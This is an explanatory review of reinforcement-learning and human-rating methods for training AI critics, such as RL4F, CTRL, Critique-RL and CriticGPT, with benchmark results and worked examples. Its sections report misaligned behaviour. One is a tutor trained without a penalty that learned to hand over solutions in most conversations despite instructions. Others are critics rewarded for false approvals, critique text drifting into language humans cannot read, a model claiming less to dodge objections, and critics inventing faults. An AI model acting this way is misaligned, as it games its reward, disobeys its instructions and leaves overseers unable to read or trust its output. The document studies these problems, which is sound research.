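RL4F did better on planning. Its ROUGE-1 score of 22.1 was 6.3 points above the bare request and 2.7 above the supervised critic. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.5 for RL4F and 1.4 for the supervised critic. RL4F's lead over the bare request is much larger than this variation, although the test set had only 169 examples. Gold critiques, the upper bound, scored 40.7, so RL4F closed about a quarter of the gap between the bare request and that bound.

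Because the critic was trained on ROUGE, a better ROUGE score could partly reflect revisions that match the reference's wording without being better plans. Akyürek and colleagues also report BLEURT and BERTScore, which use neural networks to compare two texts and were not part of the reward. On BLEURT, where higher is better, RL4F again scored highest, with −0.92 against −1.02 for the supervised critic and −1.07 for the bare request. On BERTScore, MemPrompt scored slightly higher than RL4F, 87.45 to 87.23. Akyürek and colleagues attribute MemPrompt's occasional leads to seven test cases that were almost copies of training cases.

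RL4F also trained critics of different sizes on the planning task, from 60 million to 770 million parameters. Larger critics led to clearly better plans when trained with reinforcement learning, but size made no consistent difference with supervised training alone. The example critiques may have limited the supervised critics, since a larger model could imitate them more closely, but nobody had written them with GPT-3's revisions in mind.

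In summarisation, RL4F scored 0.8 ROUGE-1 points higher than the bare request, and the supervised critic again scored slightly lower than the bare request. The critiques may explain why the scores are so close. Akyürek and colleagues found that many of RL4F's comments on summaries were repetitive or generic, such as "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed," which gives GPT-3 about as much information as "Improve the answer."

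### Truth, and giving away the answer

Both reward formulas use the revised answer and the reference but not the critique, so two critiques that lead to the same revision earn the same reward even if one is true and the other false. For a plan to pick up a large kettle, the RL4F critic wrote that the plan "tells you to reach for the kettle before you reach for it". Taken literally, this is impossible. GPT-3 responded by deleting an unnecessary step about extending a hand. In their notes on this sample, Akyürek and colleagues count the critique as pointing out a redundancy, and GPT-3 does seem to have used it that way.

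The critic could be rewarded for false approvals in a similar way. Suppose a list scores 0.75 because a word is missing, but GPT-3 tends to jumble the list when asked to add a word, which lowers the score to 0.5. "The list is correctly sorted" would then get a higher reward than an accurate critique. This could plausibly happen with a task model that often fails to act on accurate comments, and it would mislead anyone who read the critiques to find out whether the answers were right.

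A developer can make truth a condition of the reward. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) does this for a language model that tutors a student. A second language model judges the conversation and fails it if the tutor makes a false claim, confirms a student's mistake, hands over the solution, or leaves the student only trivial work.

RL4F's critic, too, could easily score well by giving away the solution, since the task model could simply copy it. Another study of tutoring provides evidence that models will learn this shortcut in training. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor through conversations about math problems with a student model whose weights were fixed. The reward was the share of the student's answers that were correct after the conversation, minus a penalty λ if language-model judges found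 that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nearly nine out of ten conversations, even though its prompt told it not to. A moderate penalty brought this rate below its starting level and kept most of the student's gain. The strongest penalty nearly stopped the tutor from giving away solutions, but the student then solved fewer problems.

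RL4F's critiques of sorted lists do not seem to give the full answer, at least in the published samples, which name a single error or approve the list. Giving it would have been hard, because the critic could write at most 20 tokens, too few for many of the longer lists, and its supervised examples never contained a full answer. Nothing in the reward discourages a critic from giving the answer when it has more room and can solve the task itself. Xie and colleagues tell their critic in its prompt not to provide direct solutions, but the unpenalised tutor learned to disregard that sort of instruction.

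Whether this is a fault depends on what the critic is for. If a developer only wants correct answers, a critique that contains the solution is enough. But the system works only on problems the critic can solve, and a person reading the critique may never learn what was wrong with the first answer.

### Semantic drift

A critic could also stop writing ordinary English. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) defines semantic drift as the use of messages in ways that don't fit their natural-language meanings. Lee, Cho and Kiela showed in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) that this can happen quickly. They connected two translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German, and trained the pair to produce good German translations. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. The German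 score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

Rewarding fluency does not fully solve this because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a message can be good English and have nothing to do with its subject. Two models could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. When Lee and colleagues added a reward for text that was probable under a language model trained on Wikipedia, the score for the English recovered to 21.6. Adding another reward for matching a picture of the scene raised it to 23.7, still below its starting value.

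Akyürek and colleagues write that RL4F does not guarantee that critiques stay in natural language, but they found minimal sign of drift. They read samples from sorting and planning and judged close to 100% of the critiques grammatical and most of them intelligible. They speculate that GPT-3 responds better to natural language than to gibberish, and that the reward therefore favours readable critiques, but they call for closer study. They list the lack of an explicit safeguard as a limitation, since drift might raise task performance while making critiques harder to interpret. The KL penalty pulls the critic towards its supervised checkpoint, which writes English, but in sorting its weight started at only 0.00001.

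The check in RL4F tests the fluency of the critiques better than their meaning. If the critic had learned to write "The list is correctly sorted" whenever GPT-3 should leave a list unchanged, even an unsorted one, the sentence would still pass any test of grammar.

Newer work gives a reason to expect this kind of reward to cause language drift. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Like a critique, this text comes between the question and the output that earns the reward. They prove that rewarding only the final answer sets no upper limit on how far the text can move from human language, whereas SFT does. The proof shows what can happen, not what usually happens, and it applies to any training run without a KL penalty in which the expected reward never falls.

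They also trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, on a single dataset, GSM8K. They measured legibility by asking other models to guess the final answer from part of the reasoning. RLVR produced less legible reasoning than SFT for the Llama and Gemma models, but there was almost no difference for the Qwen model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and Sullivan and Koller argue that drift appears when a model has to find new behaviour to earn the reward.

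A private code between writer and reader is harder to develop in RL4F than in either of these studies, because GPT-3 never changed and the critic could only use wording to which GPT-3 already responded. Lee and colleagues trained both the model that wrote the English and the model that read it, and Sullivan and Koller used a single model for both, so writer and reader could start using words in new ways together. RL4F's critic could still produce unreadable text. Sullivan and Koller cite experiments in which language models could use text compressed into a form that people cannot read.

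Their legibility test would also work for critics. A developer could give the same critiques to people, or to a task model that wasn't used in training, and check whether the revisions still improve the answers. If the critiques helped only GPT-3, their effect would depend on something other than their meaning in English.

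## Judging an answer and helping to correct it

A final score like RL4F's combines two of the critic's skills. Discrimination is its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and helpfulness is how much its critique improves the revised answer. A critic can improve at one without improving at the other.

Suppose a task model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. When the critic approves an answer, the task model keeps it. When the critic objects and gives ordinary advice, the task model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 15% of its right answers to wrong ones.

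| Critic | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Objects to everything, ordinary advice | 40 | 12 | 9 | 63 |
| Objects to everything, better advice | 40 | 18 | 9 | 69 |
| Judges perfectly, no advice | 100 | 3 | 0 | 63 |
| Judges perfectly, ordinary advice | 100 | 12 | 0 | 72 |

When the critic that always objects gives better advice, the final score rises from 63 to 69, though its verdicts are as poor as before. The perfect judge gets all 100 verdicts right but gives no advice, and the final score is still 63, the same as with a critic that gets only 40 right.

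Objecting to everything also does more harm as the task model improves. If 80 of the 100 answers had been right at first, ordinary advice would fix 6 and spoil 12, leaving 74 right. At these rates, the critic does more harm than good once the task model gets more than two thirds of its answers right without help.

### CTRL before and after reinforcement learning

In CTRL, every critique ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect, and revision stops when the verdict is "correct". Xie and colleagues could therefore measure both how well the critic judges an answer and how well it helps to correct one. They used the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct as the task model and trained a second copy as the critic.

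For the SFT stage, Xie and colleagues first had the model write critiques using hints based on test results. If a program passed every test, the hint was an instruction to give brief praise. If it failed every test, the hint was a suggestion to start again, and if it failed only some, the hint contained the error message and the failed test. They then removed the hints and trained the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and the program alone.

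The critic was then trained with reinforcement learning on 18,820 competitive-programming problems, with a reward when the revised program passed every test. PPO was unstable because its value network gave noisy estimates of how good a critique was, so GRPO was used instead. The table gives results for one round of revision on CodeContests, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Discrimination is an F1 score averaged over passing and failing programs; F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

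| Critic | Discrimination (F1) | Repaired (%) | Spoiled (%) | Pass rate after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 7.88 |
| Before training | 61.2 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After SFT | 68.6 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

SFT raised discrimination by 7 points but left the final pass rate the same as with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning barely changed discrimination but raised the pass rate by 3.4 points. The two stages improved different skills, much as in the worked example.

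The percentages of repaired and spoiled programs are shares of all problems, but only 7.88% of the first programs were correct. A spoil rate of 0.85% therefore means that the fully trained critic led the task model to break about one in nine of the correct programs. The SFT critic led it to break more than a third, despite its better F1 score. A critic's average F1 can rise even if it objects to more working programs, as long as it also catches enough additional failures.

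The trained critic's 11.76% equals the pass rate the untrained model reached when it could read the test results before writing its critique. Training made up for the missing test results, at least on this benchmark.

### What the 106.1% is relative to

Xie and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 106.1% on CodeContests. The task model's pass rate rose from 7.88% on its first attempt, without any critique, to 16.24% after five rounds of critique and revision. The gain of 8.36 percentage points is 106.1% of the starting rate. After one round, the relative gain was 49%.

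Comparing critics over the same number of rounds better shows the effect of the training. Five rounds with the untrained critic gave a pass rate of 9.21%, and five with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the critic gave 12.48%. CTRL reached 16.24%, which is 76% higher than the untrained critic's rate and 30% higher than GPT-4o's. Over five rounds, the task model spoiled 2.42% of programs with either of the other critics and 0.85% with CTRL, no more than after one round.

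The relative gain is large partly because the baseline is low. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, five rounds with CTRL raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.4%, a relative gain of 9%. On MBPP+, which has easier Python tasks, the pass rate rose from 77.8% to 78.7%, a relative gain of 1%.

CTRL also helped a stronger task model that it had not trained with. GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds with CTRL's critiques, but stayed at 20.6% after five rounds with its own. CTRL had no such advantage on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4o reached 34.1% with CTRL's critiques, 35.2% with its own and 35.5% with those of the untrained Qwen model.

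Rewarding only a pass or a fail may have made the revised programs slower. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the Qwen model's programs ran out of time after a CTRL critique, compared with 10.5% of its first attempts. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to more comprehensive solutions. The overall pass rate still rose.

A critic that gives verdicts can also serve as a scoring model. On JudgeBench's answer pairs, CTRL picked the correct answer 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xie and colleagues found that this was comparable to stronger general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that CTRL did better on code than on other subjects. CTRL was trained only on programs, so some of its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones carried over to other kinds of question.

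### Why a correct revision is a weak lesson in judgment

CTRL's reward improves discrimination only indirectly. *Critique-RL* tested three rewards of this kind on GSM8K with 3-billion-parameter models. The first was 1 for a correct revision, the second was the change in correctness from the initial answer to the revision, and the third was 1 for repairing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one.

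The first two rewards produced conservative critics. With these critics, the task model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but did not correct many more wrong answers. The third reward produced an aggressive critic, which led the task model to correct more wrong answers but did not reduce the number of right answers it changed to wrong ones. Under all three rewards, the critic became better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind.

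A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the critic believes an answer is wrong with probability q, and the task model always keeps an answer that the critic approves. After an objection, it repairs a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. If only a correct revision earns the reward, objecting is the better choice when

q · f > (1 − q) · s,  or q > s / (s + f)

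With the 30% and 15% from the worked example, the critic should object whenever q is above one third. If the task model could repair only 5% of its wrong answers, the critic should object only if it is more than 75% sure the answer is wrong. The third reward multiplies s by 0.2, which lowers the threshold in the worked example to 9%, so the critic should object to almost any answer. In each case, the verdict that earns the most reward can differ from the one that is more likely to be correct given what the critic knows.

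*Critique-RL* therefore rewards verdicts separately. In stage I, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever the task model does next. Under this reward alone, the critic should call the answer wrong whenever q, the probability that it is wrong, is above one half. Stage II rewards a correct revision and adds 0.2 for a correct verdict. A KL penalty keeps the critic near the stage I checkpoint, so that it keeps its learned ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

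The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter models on two sets of math problems. "Verdicts" is the percentage of first answers that the critic judged correctly.

| Critic's training | MATH, after revision (%) | MATH, verdicts (%) | AQuA, after revision (%) | AQuA, verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9 | – | 50.0 | – |
| SFT only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
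| Stages I and II | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Stage I only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage II only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both stages, but no verdict reward or KL penalty in stage II | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |

On MATH, the stage I critic was far better than the CTRL critic at judging answers, but its critiques led to slightly less accurate revisions. The full method beat CTRL by 13.5 points on verdicts and by only 2.5 on revised answers. Telling the task model that its answer is wrong is evidently not enough for it to solve a hard problem.

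The ablations give stronger evidence for rewarding correct verdicts than for training in two stages. Stage II already rewards correct verdicts, and adding stage I gained only 1 point on MATH, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7, and nearly 3 points on AQuA, or seven of the 254 test questions. Removing the verdict reward and the KL penalty from stage II lowered discrimination on AQuA by more than 8 points, which is stronger evidence that a critic rewarded only for revisions can get worse at judging answers.

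In a further test, an outside verifier identified the wrong answers, so the critic only had to give advice. The two-stage critic still led to the best revisions. Learning to judge answers seems to have improved its advice as well, although the two skills are distinct.

*ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in images with text, uses a similar pair of rewards. Its critic gets one for scoring correct drafts high and incorrect ones low, and another for giving feedback that improves a fixed model's revision.

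### When the better revision is the one a judge prefers

Conversations and summaries have no verifiable reward. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the test of correctness with a preference between answers. They call their method Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO).

For each first answer, a critic writes four critiques, and the task model makes five revisions from each. A judge, the openly released model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each revision with the first answer in both orders. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The average over the five revisions is the critique's utility, so a critique whose revisions win three times, tie once and lose once has a utility of 0.7.

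RCO uses this utility as r in the KL-penalised objective. As with DPO, the exact solution to that objective gives a simpler training loss. Yu and colleagues use the four critiques to estimate how much more or less probable each one should become, then train the critic towards those estimates with a squared-error loss.

RCO falls between training for human preference and training for task success. As in CTRL, the critic's reward depends on how the answer changes after revision, but as in RLHF, "better" means preferred. A judge model chooses the better answer during training, so the reward reflects human preference only as far as the judge's choices do. Like a preference reward model, the judge may favour a fluent revision that is still wrong.

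The reward for a tie also encourages the critic to find fault, and nothing in the reward requires it to recognise a correct answer. If an answer is already right and the critic approves it, the task model will probably leave it unchanged, and the critique will score about 0.5. If the critic suggests a clearer layout and the judge prefers the result, the critique scores 1.

Even so, the revisions became more accurate. Yu and colleagues compared RCO with a critic trained by DPO on the same judge's preferences between pairs of critiques. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the critic, across task models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

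| Critic's training | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP (code) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, first answers | 17.1 | 42.1 | 35.8 | 49.1 |
| No further training | 25.4 | 58.1 | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| Preferences between critiques | 21.9 | 60.8 | 39.0 | 50.7 |
| Preferences between answers (RCO) | 32.3 | 71.0 | 41.1 | 59.6 |

Training on preferences between critiques helped on GSM8K but hurt on the other three benchmarks, while RCO helped on all four. The two methods also differ in their loss functions and in how many judgments they use, so what the preferences compare may not explain the whole gap. RCO stayed ahead when Yu and colleagues cut it to two critiques with one revision each, so the number of judgments is a less likely explanation.

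RCO's reward, which comes from judging revisions, tracked correctness fairly well here, probably because a 72-billion-parameter judge can solve many of these problems itself. The critic trained with the least accurate judge tested did worst, while the other judges, including the critic's own base model, gave results similar to one another.

Human evaluators compared critiques of 200 answers and, separately, the revisions that followed. RCO's critiques beat those of the critic trained on critique preferences by 8.5 percentage points (wins minus losses), those of the untrained critic by 31 points, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model by 50.5. For the revisions, RCO's lead over the three was nearly the same, at 20.5, 22.5 and 19.5 points respectively. People liked the preference-trained critic's critiques better than those of the other two alternatives, but those critiques did not lead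 to clearly better answers. Yu and colleagues found them thorough but often vague about what to change.

### Separating the critique from the second attempt

A task model may also improve its answer without using the critique. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore selects a critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

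*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar condition into the reward for creative writing and research reports. The reward, TAIScore, comes from a judge model that reads the prompt, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the task model followed the critique, and whether that aspect of the answer improved.

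To isolate the effect of the critique, Kim and colleagues kept the first answers and the task model fixed and changed only the feedback. The first answers averaged 72.33 on WritingBench.

| Feedback before the revision | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| TAIScore critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
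| 8-billion-parameter critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 1.90 |
| 8-billion-parameter critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| 8-billion-parameter critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

About a third of the best critic's gain would have come from a second attempt alone. The rest depended on the critique matching the answer, since swapping in the same critic's comments on another answer removed most of the benefit. Critics rewarded for better revisions beat critics rewarded for good-looking critiques by only 0.2 points, a much smaller gap than in Yu and colleagues' accuracy tests. In this comparison, the reward for revisions and the final score are both based on judgments of writing quality, so we can't tell from it which critic makes answers more correct.

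The benefit of a critique also depends on which model receives it. When Kim and colleagues compared critics without training them, larger critics got higher ratings for their critiques but led to little extra improvement in the same task model. Larger task models improved more from the same critiques. The researchers then trained three critics from one checkpoint, each with a different task model, and used their critiques to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained with it, and by 2.75 and 2.29 points with the critics trained with two smaller models.

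### Training the critic with the task model, or against it

If a critic works best with the task model it trained on, it may become less useful as that model changes. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes how a frozen critic's comments can become redundant or misleading as an agent learns, and proposes updating both together. Kim and colleagues tested this by training the critic and task model alternately for three rounds. With the same total number of training prompts, the task model scored 76.72 on WritingBench, compared with 75.96 when they trained the critic once. Human judges preferred the alternating version's answers on 36 of 49 prompts and the other version's on 5.

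Training can also change how the task model responds to criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) uses a reward that distinguishes a model that abandons a correct answer after criticism from one that was wrong all along. If this makes the model less likely to abandon correct answers, a critic that objects too often will do less damage.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained a single model to write web pages, criticise them and revise them. As a critic, the model reads the requirements and the page's code but not the test results. Its reward for discrimination is

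D = (share of failed requirements judged correctly) + (share of satisfied requirements judged correctly) − 1

A critic that approves everything, or objects to everything, gets 0 when a page has both kinds of requirement. The critic's reward for helpfulness, H, is the average test score of three revisions minus the original page's score. The critic trains on D alone for 15 updates, then on H + 0.2 · D.

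Meng and colleagues compared this schedule with simpler ones, using the same 9-billion-parameter model and training data. The table shows scores on two benchmarks of working web pages, before and after revision.

| Critic's reward | WebRise, first page → revision | WebGen-Bench, first page → revision |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, revision only | 35.6 → 40.0 | 22.6 → 26.7 |
| Discrimination only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
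| Helpfulness only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| Discrimination first, then both | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |

The staged schedule had the best final scores, which agrees with the two-stage results in *Critique-RL*. But it did not produce the largest improvement between the first page and its revision. On WebGen-Bench, revision added 11.9 points with the helpfulness reward alone and 4.7 with the staged schedule. On WebRise, revision added the most when there was no critic.

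Much of the staged schedule's lead was already present in the first pages, before the model had critiqued them. Because one set of weights does all three jobs, learning to criticise pages can change how the model writes them. Better first pages also leave fewer easy faults to repair. The final scores therefore support the training schedule as a whole, but they don't show that it made the critiques more helpful.

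A critic can also train against the task model. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic reads an answer and names one thing likely to be wrong with it, such as a false date or an input that would break a program. An outside validator then checks the claim. If the flaw is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the task model gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The task model never revises its answer in response to the critique, so the critic learns to find errors but not to help repair them.

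Such a critic can greatly reduce the amount of checking needed. When Qwen3-8B learned to write eight-sentence biographies this way, the share of its claims that were correct rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed nearly six times as many checks.

Wu and colleagues also froze the critic while the task model kept learning. For biographies by the smaller Qwen3-4B, this gave a slightly higher share of correct facts, 82.5% against 81.7%, but the model had partly learned to avoid objections by claiming less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning and 19.6 before any training.

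For programs, 42.3% of the frozen critic's proposed tests exposed a real bug at first, but this fell to 33.9% as the task model adapted. The critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. With that critic, the task model solved 93.3% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 92.1% with the frozen critic. The difference is two problems, so the frozen critic's falling success rate is better evidence that it becomes outdated.

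## Critics trained on human ratings of their critiques

A developer can have people rate critiques and train the critic to write ones that rate highly, whether or not anyone revises the answer. This doesn't require a task model to write a revision or a way to judge it, as rewarding the critic through the revised answer does. OpenAI researchers used human ratings of critiques this way in 2024, two years after their colleagues built a critic that imitated human critiques.

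### Imitation first

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to criticise summaries. Each summary answered a question about a passage, such as what the setting of a story is. One summary wrongly gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the story is set in a video game.

Saunders and colleagues had paid labellers write about 15,000 critiques to train a model. The labellers also gave about 42,000 yes-or-no judgments on whether a model's critique was valid and helpful, and the model that wrote the critiques also learned to predict these judgments. Its probability of "yes" served as a helpfulness score. The researchers used no reinforcement learning, so the score only ranked critiques the model had already written.

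They then asked labellers to find flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight model critiques sorted by this score. The writers of some summaries had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model critiques and 27% without them. The model critiques did not make labellers noticeably more gullible, since the writers judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers'.

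The ratings also contained some information about which critiques help with revision. When the model revised its own summaries, critiques seemed to improve them only if Saunders and colleagues picked the critique with the highest helpfulness score from several. These results were noisy, and choosing the best of eight revisions written without a critique may have worked even better.

### Planting bugs to make ratings reliable

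McAleese and colleagues turned the ratings into a reward and used RLHF to train CriticGPT on Python programs, most of which ChatGPT had written in response to real requests. Critiques of such programs are difficult to rate because a rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure claim is true and may not know what the critique has missed.

For most of the training data, contractors therefore began by editing a program to add a subtle bug and describing the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then compared three model critiques with their own description. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on these questions:

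- whether it pointed out the planted bug
- whether it missed any other clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained a fake problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, relative to the others

The reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking, but the contractors knew about at least one real bug when they ranked the critiques. That knowledge seems to have mattered a lot. In tests where GPT-4 stood in for the human raters, critics trained only on critiques of unedited programs did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to, and that this made the reward model worse. Liu and colleagues' reward models similarly improved when annotators could look up facts and have code run.

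### What the raters preferred

For the main evaluation, contractors saw a description of a known bug and four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written the critiques. Contractors had planted some of the bugs, and ChatGPT had made the others in answers that an earlier rater had marked down. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote the human critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each.

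On planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique in 63% of comparisons. The 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary use because the training data consisted mostly of planted bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

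None of this measures whether the critiques lead to better programs. The researchers assumed that raters who catch more bugs produce better training data, because testing this by training and comparing models with and without assisted raters would have cost too much. In one experiment that did check correctness, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two competition programs passed its tests, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly.

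### More real faults, more invented ones

McAleese and colleagues found that both CriticGPT and ChatGPT invented bugs in programs or complained about trivia much more often than the human contractors did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. The models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

Suppose a critic has four possible comments on a program, with 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% chances of being correct. If it makes only the first two, it reports 1.5 real faults and 0.5 false ones on average. Making the other two as well adds 0.4 real faults and 1.6 false ones, for a total of 1.9 real and 2.1 false.

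Reinforcement learning on its own moved CriticGPT towards caution. Its comments became more accurate, but on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. It had also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues corrected for this with a search. The critic writes several continuations of a critique, each starting with a quotation from the program, and the reward model picks the best two to extend. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the search returns the one with the highest value of

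reward model score + m · (number of quoted passages)

For instance, a short critique with one comment might score 2.0, and a long critique with four comments might score 1.4. With m at 0.1, the search picks the short critique, by 2.1 to 1.8. With m at 0.3, it picks the long one, by 2.6 to 2.3. So a developer can choose the balance without retraining the critic, but the researchers did not know which balance would help raters most.

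Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's but contained fewer invented faults and nitpicks.

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of hardware designs and found that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. The reviewers also missed real bugs more often than their results on artificial bugs suggested, which is another reason to trust results on natural bugs more. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code. False reports take time to check. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl stopped offering rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed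 the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### One bug, two reviews

The two kinds of reward can differ for critiques of the function that returns `sorted(xs)[-2]`. One critic writes, "Repeated values count twice. Sort set(xs) instead." Another thanks the programmer for a neat solution, explains how sorting works, and suggests a docstring, type hints and a more descriptive variable name. The second review is accurate and polite, but it doesn't mention the problem with duplicates.

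CTRL gives the short remark a higher reward because it leads the task model to write a program that passes its tests. After the long review, the task model will probably write a well-documented function with the same bug. If it happened to fix the bug while tidying up, both critiques would get the same reward.

With ratings, the result depends on what the raters know. A contractor who has a description of the duplicate bug can see that the long review misses it, and the form penalises that. Without the description, the rater still has an advantage over someone comparing two programs, because the short remark says where to look. Suppose every rater who checks the remark prefers it, and only 20% of the rest do. If a share n of raters check, the remark wins a majority when

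n + 0.2 · (1 − n) > 0.5,  or n > 0.375

If fewer than 37.5% of raters check, a reward model fitted to this pair will score the courteous review higher, and reinforcement learning will produce more reviews like it.

When two critiques both miss a fault, nothing in them alerts raters to it. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human judgments on critiques of AI agents' work, reviewed only runs in which a model had flagged an error, because looking for errors in the rest would have meant repeating the whole evaluation. Raters can therefore detect false alarms with less work than omissions, unless someone has planted a fault beforehand.

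The 2024 form also has no question about how to fix the bug. A remark that said only "Repeated values count twice" might rate as highly as one that also recommended `set`, although a weak task model might need the recommendation. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) explicitly requires critiques to explain the fix, as well as to be accurate and complete, because its annotators write them for a model that must use them to correct a video caption.

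### Rating the parts of a critique

Later work has mostly tried to make "a good critique" more specific than an overall preference. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, a reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run programs. They judged CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment, and they put fewer false alarms ahead of finding every bug. In their view, the reviewer should look for comments that maximise

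P(correct) · (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) · (cost of a false alarm)

If catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15, a comment is worth making once it is more than 27% likely to be correct. A style comment that saves 4 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct. By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms from automated checks used to train code-writing models, because they want to catch more mistakes. They warn that one verifier used for both purposes could fail at both.

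More than 80% of users' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The second figure is closer to a measure of usefulness, but a programmer can act on a mistaken comment.

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward for reviews of scientific papers into claims that a judge can check one at a time. A point in a review counts only if its premises are correct and it raises a serious concern about one of the reviewed paper's main claims. The critic's reward combines the share of its points that count with the share of known good points that it covers. A critic therefore can't gain much from a long list of weak objections or from a single safe objection.

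The data show why imitating reviewers is risky. Of 23,215 review points, about 62% from human reviewers and the rest from a language model, 45% did not rest on clearly correct premises. The resulting 4-billion-parameter critic outperformed one of the same size trained on preferences between whole reviews. However, the test used the same criteria as the reward, which gave the resulting critic an advantage. The training also improved the model's reviews of code, legal contracts and stories, which is more informative than that comparison.

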